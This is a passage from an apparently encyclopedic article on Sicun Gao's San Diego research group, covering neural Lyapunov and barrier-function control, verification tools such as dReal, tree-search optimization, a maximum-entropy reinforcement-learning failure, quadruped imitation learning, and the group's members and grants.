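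The final checks also left out a ball around the target, with a radius of 0.2 for the pendulum and 0.1 for the other problems, according to the formula in the paper. Chang and colleagues described disturbances inside the ball as physically insignificant, but for the robot the ball's radius is a fifth of the region's. The falsifier's query also doesn't test for the gap between inner and outer values of V that the 2019 rules require. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) studied a closely related setting, where time moves in steps. They showed that even when the check leaves out a ball, the machine reaches the ball in finite time and keeps returning to it. Between visits it strays only a limited distance, which shrinks with the ball.

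For the two larger problems, the ducted fan and the robot, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions after training to avoid numerical trouble in dReal. They therefore verified the strict conditions in full only on the two problems with two state variables.

### Larger systems with weaker guarantees

The falsifier's task is NP-hard, and a drone flying in three dimensions has 12 state variables. In 2021 Gao published two methods that drop the complete check so they can handle bigger problems.

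In *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (2021), Chang and Gao also removed the need for a known model. Their program learns by trial and error, and estimates V′ by dividing the change in V between two consecutive states by the time between them. During training, it penalizes actions that make V rise. The method relies on a theorem by Shenyu Liu, Daniel Liberzon and Vadim Zharnitsky, which shows that trajectories still end up near the target if V violates its conditions only in scattered patches that are each small enough.

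The method learned to steer a simulated 12-variable quadrotor along a path, where an earlier Lyapunov-based learning method failed. In a driving task, all the methods tested learned the training route, but the new controller also performed well on an unfamiliar one. But the certificate is much weaker than dReal's. Confirming that the patches are small requires sampling the space on a fine grid, and even ten points per variable would mean 10¹² points for the quadrotor. The permitted patch size also depends on the machine's dynamics, which the program does not have access to.

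*Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2021), which Gao co-wrote with Charles Dawson, Zengyi Qin and Chuchu Fan of MIT, addresses uncertainty about the model. Controllers that use separate Lyapunov and barrier functions can get stuck when every move towards the target is unsafe. The group trained a single function V to do both jobs, with V at most a threshold c at safe states and above c at unsafe ones. To allow for a drone of uncertain mass, the controller picks an input that makes V fall fast enough for both the lightest and the heaviest version. Because the uncertain quantities enter the equations linearly, the same input also works for every mass in between.

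The group compared this controller in simulation with robust model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead and recalculates the plan at every step. The learned controller kept both a Segway and a docking satellite safe in all trials. The better of two MPC versions kept the Segway safe in 21% of trials, and MPC kept the satellite safe in 39%. The learned controller took 4 to 19 milliseconds per decision, while MPC took at least 170. But MPC used a linear approximation of each machine, which put it at a disadvantage on the most nonlinear tasks. MPC was more accurate than the learned controller on one of the two car models and on the larger drone.

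The learned function still violated its conditions in small parts of the state space, and 17% of trials on a flat quadrotor model failed to reach the goal without a collision. Dawson and colleagues acknowledged that good performance in tests does not replace rigorous verification.

Gao's later work on barrier functions has aimed to make them easier to verify and to learn them from data that is easier to obtain. SEEV, a method from 2024, uses networks that are linear on each of many small pieces of the state space. An exact verifier has to examine every piece that the safety boundary crosses, so SEEV trains the network so that the boundary crosses fewer pieces. A 2025 project estimated barrier functions from data recorded in advance, which suits machines that are expensive or dangerous to experiment on.

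### Rival verifiers

Other groups kept the complete check but replaced dReal. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) used mixed-integer programming, which optimizes a linear objective when some variables must be whole numbers. It suits networks of ReLU or leaky ReLU units, whose output follows one straight line for positive inputs and another for negative ones. A 0-or-1 variable indicates which line applies. The solver can then find the worst violation of the Lyapunov conditions, whereas dReal returns any violation it happens to find.

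This let Dai and colleagues certify neural-network controllers. On a six-variable drone, their controller succeeded from 9,996 of 10,000 starting states, while LQR succeeded from 8,078. They also handled the 12-variable drone, using about 66 hours of computing. But their proofs apply to a neural network that approximates the machine's equations. For the 12-variable drone the approximation was rough, and V sometimes rose when they simulated the original equations, although the drone always reached its target.

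Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by enclosing the true equations between linear upper and lower bounds. They also used bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through a network layer by layer to limit its possible outputs. Their comparison with Neural Lyapunov Control used dReal to check the older methods:

| Method | Pendulum: region size | Pendulum: seconds | Path following: region size | Path following: seconds |
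|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 14 | under 1 | 1.0 | under 1 |
| Sum of squares | 6 | under 1 | 1.8 | under 1 |
| Neural Lyapunov Control | 11 | 28 | 1.4 | 151 |
| Wu and colleagues | 61 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The regions for the two neural methods are averages over repeated runs. In this test Neural Lyapunov Control did worse than LQR on the pendulum, where the original paper had reported a region three times as large as LQR's. The set-ups differed, and the test used time steps although the method was designed for continuous time, but the advantage over LQR evidently depends on such details.

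Wu and colleagues also certified controllers for a pole balanced on a cart, in under two hours, and for a drone taking off in a vertical plane, in about 13 hours. None of the older methods could certify a controller for either system within the time limit. Wu and colleagues wrote that solvers such as dReal scale poorly in their setting, but the change of solver doesn't explain the whole improvement. Their program first looks for violations with a fast gradient search and calls the exact verifier only after that search finishes. Without the gradient search, the pendulum took more than 300 seconds, over ten times as long as with Neural Lyapunov Control.

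A faster verifier doesn't help if training stalls before it produces a good candidate. In *PolarNet*, Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) described how this can happen when a network learns a V with a second dip away from the target. The slope of V is zero at the bottom of the dip, so V′ is zero there whatever the controller does. That breaks the strict condition but adds nothing to the loss, so even if a falsifier found that exact state, training on it might not change the network. Zhong and colleagues proposed a network whose structure allows V to be flat only at the target. They noted that adding counterexamples to the training set, as Gao's group does, eases the problem without eliminating it.

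### Gao's stated aims

In the abstract of his talk *Correct-by-Learning Methods for Reliable Control*, Gao argued for two changes in formal methods. The first is to build correctness in during design instead of verifying the finished system. Neural Lyapunov Control does this by developing the controller and its proof together. The second is to move from "all-or-nothing guarantees" to measures of risk, because real systems are nonlinear and uncertain. His published methods have gone less far in this direction. The 2021 papers allow small violations and report success rates in simulation, but neither proves a limit on the probability of failure.

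The US National Science Foundation funded the programme from March 2021 to February 2026 through a CAREER award, its most prestigious grant for early-career faculty. Ismael named autonomous cars and unmanned aircraft as the intended uses in UC San Diego's announcement, *Two CSE Professors Receive NSF CAREER Awards*. In *Career*, the project's public abstract, Gao wrote that systems which physically engage people need "rigorous guarantees of safety". He called the lack of formal assurance the main obstacle to wider use of autonomous systems, so he presents verification as a way to get them adopted as well as to prevent accidents.

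When Chang, Roohi and Gao listed the obstacles to using deep reinforcement learning in practical control, they cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others.

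## The San Diego research group and its work since 2021

Since 2021 Gao has published on certificates, route planning for teams of robots, fairness in automated decisions, and diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. On his homepage, Gao connects these subjects by explaining that he looks for problems that are "posed in numerical or statistical forms" but can benefit from the combinatorial methods of automated reasoning. The hard part of such a problem is choosing among a huge number of possibilities, though it may look like calculus or statistics.

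Gao's group has published a paper on each of three such problems. The first is finding the lowest point of a function, which may lie in any of exponentially many valleys. The second is controlling a drone near its limits, when only a few commands may keep it in the air. The third is choosing the order in which a four-legged robot puts its feet down, out of a vast number of possible orders.

### Tree search for nonlinear functions

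dReal looks for solutions of a formula by splitting and pruning boxes, and a program can minimize a function in much the same way. In branch-and-bound, the standard exact approach, the program calculates a lower bound on the function in each box. It discards any box whose bound is above the best value found so far. With many variables, the number of boxes can grow exponentially. Zhai, Qin and Gao (2024), in *Sample-and-Bound for Non-convex Optimization*, used the bounds to decide where to search next instead of covering the whole domain systematically.

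They adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Their program repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the box that covers the whole domain, it moves to the smaller box with the highest score, and continues until it reaches one it has not yet divided.
2. It samples points there, divides the box among them, and improves each point with a short local search. It then uses interval arithmetic to bound the function on each new box.
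3. It estimates the function's slope and curvature from the samples and jumps to the point where they predict a minimum. It attaches a box around that point directly to the top of the tree, so that later rounds can reach it quickly.
4. It passes the best value and the lowest bound back up the tree.

With the weights used in the tests, the score of a box is

u = −y − 50L − 0.5V + 0.5√(log Nₚ / N)

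where y is the lowest value found in the box, L is the lower bound, V is the logarithm of the box's volume, and N and Nₚ count the visits to the box and to its parent. Suppose the best value in box A is 1 and its lower bound is 0.9, while the best value in box B is 3 and its lower bound is −2. The first two terms give −46 for A and 97 for B. If the other terms are similar, the program searches B, because nothing in A can be lower than 0.9.

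Zhai and colleagues ran 16 tests, each with five random seeds. The table shows average results for six of the tests, where lower is better. Dual annealing and CMA are established sampling methods.

| Function | Variables | New method | Dual annealing | CMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 100 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Levy | 100 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 2.0 |
| Michalewicz | 200 | −172.6 | −199.1 | −43.1 |
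| Biggsbi1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 72.4 |
| Harkerp | 100 | −0.93 | −0.68 | −0.32 |
| Neural network fitted to Michalewicz | 100 | −17.5 | −14.6 | −12.7 |

The new method had the best average in four of the 16 tests and tied for best in a fifth. Two of the four wins were on Biggsbi1 and Harkerp, which the commercial solver BARON solves instantly. Zhai and colleagues left BARON out of the comparison for that reason, and because it cannot handle some of the other functions. They write that CMA performed best on Levy, followed by their own method and dual annealing, but their figures show dual annealing first at every size and the new method behind both dual annealing and CMA.

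The new method generally evaluates the function fewer times than dual annealing but takes longer. On the 200-variable Michalewicz function, it used about a fifteenth as many samples but took 14 times as long.

These results come only from tests. Zhai and colleagues state that the program will eventually get close to the optimum because it always has some chance of sampling every region. But pure random guessing has the same property, and they give no limit on how long it would take. The method accepts no constraints other than a range for each variable, so in its current form it could not replace the search in dReal.

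### When a bonus for randomness misleads a controller

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Maximum-entropy methods add a bonus for choosing actions more randomly. At each step the program receives r + αH, where r is the reward, H is the entropy (randomness) of its choice, and α sets the bonus's weight. The bonus encourages exploration and can make a controller more robust.

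Soft actor-critic (SAC), a leading method of this kind, does well on standard benchmarks, but robotics researchers mostly use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which works without the bonus. Zhang, Chang and Gao offered an explanation for this in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025).

They start with a small example. The program picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. The program then picks a second number from the same range. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 point, and any other number loses 20. In the bad state, every number loses 1 point. The best plan is to go to the good state and then pick a number near zero.

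With α = 1, the maximum-entropy objective is higher in the bad state. There the program can choose at random from an interval of length 2, which has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, so its total is −1 + 0.69 = −0.31. In the good state it must stay within an interval of length 0.2, with an entropy of ln 0.2, or about −1.61. Entropy can be negative when the choice is from a continuous range. The total is then 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. The small discount that the example applies to later rewards does not change the order.

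SAC learned to go to the bad state, while PPO learned to go to the good one. More training would not help SAC, because the bad state scores higher under its objective. A smaller bonus would help, since the good state scores higher once α falls below about 0.87. But Zhang and colleagues showed that for any positive α, some reward in the bad state produces the same failure.

They also proved that, in any problem with continuous actions, one can make any behaviour at a chosen state optimal for the maximum-entropy objective without changing the truly best policy. To do this, one inserts an extra step after that state, where some actions continue as before and the rest lead to a dead end, then adjusts the dead end's reward and the share of actions that lead there. Doing this at every state can make the maximum-entropy optimum as bad as the worst possible policy.

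The theorem concerns problems built to contain the trap, so it doesn't show how common such traps are in practice. To gather evidence on that, the group compared SAC and PPO on six simulated tasks. SAC did worse than PPO on a fast vehicle, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot, and better on a hopping robot, a two-link arm and a simple obstacle course. On the quadrotor, SAC learned well when it controlled only thrust and pitch, but it always failed when it had to set each of the four rotor speeds, a task on which PPO succeeded.

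SAC and PPO also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot show that the bonus is the cause. Better evidence comes from a version of SAC that estimates future rewards both with and without the bonus, and ignores the bonus at states where the two estimates differ greatly. This change raised the average score from −475 to −248 on the quadrotor and from −2,004 to −1,250 on the vehicle, though the vehicle scores varied widely between runs. On the hopping robot, the average fell slightly, from 3,484 to 3,285.

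Zhang and colleagues did not propose this version for general use, because comparing the two estimates is unrealistic with many variables. They suggested their results might also matter for attacks on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, but did not test this.

### Walking from a few seconds of data

Each foot of a four-legged robot is either on the ground or in the air. That gives 16 combinations at any instant and about a million sequences over five time steps. Engineers who control such robots with equations therefore usually fix the order of footfalls in advance. In *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how much recorded walking a neural network needs if it learns only from the recording, without practice.

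They argue that very little is needed, because walking repeats itself. Suppose we look at the robot only when its front left foot lands. In a steady walk, its state is the same at every landing. A small stumble changes that state slightly, and the walk is stable if this error shrinks from one landing to the next.

For small errors, the correction the controller must apply is approximately proportional to the error. The amount of data needed to learn such a correction depends on how many coefficients it has, not on the size of the network. A few seconds of walking also include many footfalls, the moments that matter most for stability.

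Copying the expert's actions can still fail, because the network may not learn how the expert responds to errors. In the earlier example x′ = x + u, the controller u = −2x brings x back to zero. If every recorded state is very close to zero, a network that always outputs u = 0 matches the recording almost perfectly. But with that network in control, x grows exponentially.

The group's method, latent variation regularization, adds a second term to the training loss to address this:

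1. The program pairs each recorded state with up to 32 of its nearest neighbours in the recording.
2. For each pair, it calculates the change in the expert's action and the change in the network's last hidden layer.
3. It compares the directions of these changes across pairs. If the expert's action changes in a similar direction for two pairs, training pushes the hidden layer to do the same.

The network can then learn the pattern of the expert's corrections without anyone having to estimate the coefficients.

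In simulation, the new method matched the expert's performance after training on a single recording. Plain copying needed far more data, even though both methods reproduced the recorded actions about equally well. The group then trained controllers for a real robot, a Unitree Go2, using at most two five-second recordings per task. The robot walked forwards, sideways and backwards, and one controller trained on a flat indoor floor also worked on grass. The robot failed to walk with controllers trained by plain copying on the same data.

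However, Zhang and colleagues do not give success rates for the tests on the real robot. The few seconds of data also came from an expert policy trained by reinforcement learning, so collecting them required a controller that could already walk.

The mathematical argument explains why the method might work but does not prove that the trained robot is stable. The estimate of how much data is needed is a standard statistical bound that assumes the samples are well spread around each important state. The group did not check that assumption for the recordings or produce a certificate for the finished controller.

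### Students and collaborators

Gao's homepage lists the first positions of former group members. The table includes the former members who worked on papers listed there.

| Name | Position in the group | Work with Gao | First post afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ya-Chien Chang | PhD, 2025 | Neural Lyapunov control, maximum entropy | Research scientist, Familiar Machines and Magic |
| Zhizhen Qin | PhD, 2025 | Barrier functions, tree search | Applied scientist, Amazon |
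| Chenning Yu | PhD, 2025 | Robot motion planning | Machine-learning engineer, Nvidia |
| Yaoguang Zhai | PhD, 2024 | Tree search for optimization | Applied scientist, Amazon |
| Armaiti Ardeshiricham | PhD, 2020 | Secure hardware design | Researcher, Apple |
| Nima Roohi | Postdoc, 2018–20 | Neural Lyapunov control | Applied scientist, Amazon |
| Jacek Cyranka | Postdoc, 2017–19 | Bounds on trajectories | Assistant professor, University of Warsaw |
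| Milan Ganai | BS/MS, 2024 | Safe reinforcement learning | PhD student, Stanford |
| Eric Yu | BS/MS, 2024 | Fairness in automated decisions | PhD student, MIT |
| Yuda Song | BS, 2020 | Adapting learned policies | PhD student, Carnegie Mellon |

At San Diego, Gao has worked with Sylvia Herbert on reachability, which concerns the states a machine can get into, and its use in safe reinforcement learning. Henrik Christensen co-wrote the walking paper and the 2025 work on learning barrier functions from recorded data. Tsui-Wei Weng and Gao have studied ways to measure the safety of self-driving controllers and to make learned controllers more robust.

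In 2023, Gao's paper with Herbert and others on using neural barrier functions to avoid moving obstacles won the RoboCup Best Paper Award at IROS, a major robotics conference. A paper by Tong Huang, Gao and Le Xie on applying neural Lyapunov functions to small connected power grids won a prize the same year from a technical committee of the IEEE Power & Energy Society.

### Grants and the move to language models

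The US Air Force gave Gao a Young Investigator Award with three years of funding in 2018. In UC San Diego's announcement, Rojas-Rocha wrote that the Air Force planned to use the resulting open-source tools to develop "mission-critical autonomous systems". Gao is also a faculty researcher at TILOS, a research institute for AI and optimization funded by the National Science Foundation. AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid* lists his projects there as decisions under uncertainty, optimization without derivatives, and search methods for nonlinear SMT.

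Amazon has funded related work through five Research Awards, which Amazon's profile of Gao lists as follows:

| Year | Project |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Interior search methods in SMT |
| 2022 | Monte Carlo tree methods for decision-making in dReal |
| 2023 | Proof Optimization and Generalization in dReal |
| 2024 | Monte Carlo Trees with Conflict Models for Proof Search |
| 2025 | Quantitative reasoning in language-model agents, tested and improved with coding tasks and formal tools |

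Gao's CV dates each award a year later than Amazon does. Amazon seems to use the year of the application round, while the CV uses the year of the announcement. For example, Clementi (2023) reported the award from the autumn 2022 round in April 2023, in *CSE Faculty Recognized with Amazon Research Awards*.

The first four titles concern search and proofs in automated reasoning. An SMT solver constantly chooses which box to split or which statement to try first. In a sound solver, these choices can greatly change how long a proof takes to find, but they cannot make it wrong.

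The 2025 project applies formal tools to agents based on large language models, which write code and use software to carry out tasks. Its title suggests that the agents will work on coding problems in an isolated environment and that the tools will help test or improve their reasoning about quantities. A solver might check what a network proposes, as in neural Lyapunov control, but Amazon Science's *Fall 2025 Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* gives only the title. Gao's homepage listed no papers on language-model agents in April 2026. The project had probably barely begun by then, since Hamed Zamani, another winner from the same round, received his award in May, according to CIIR's *Amazon Selects Hamed Zamani for Research Award*.
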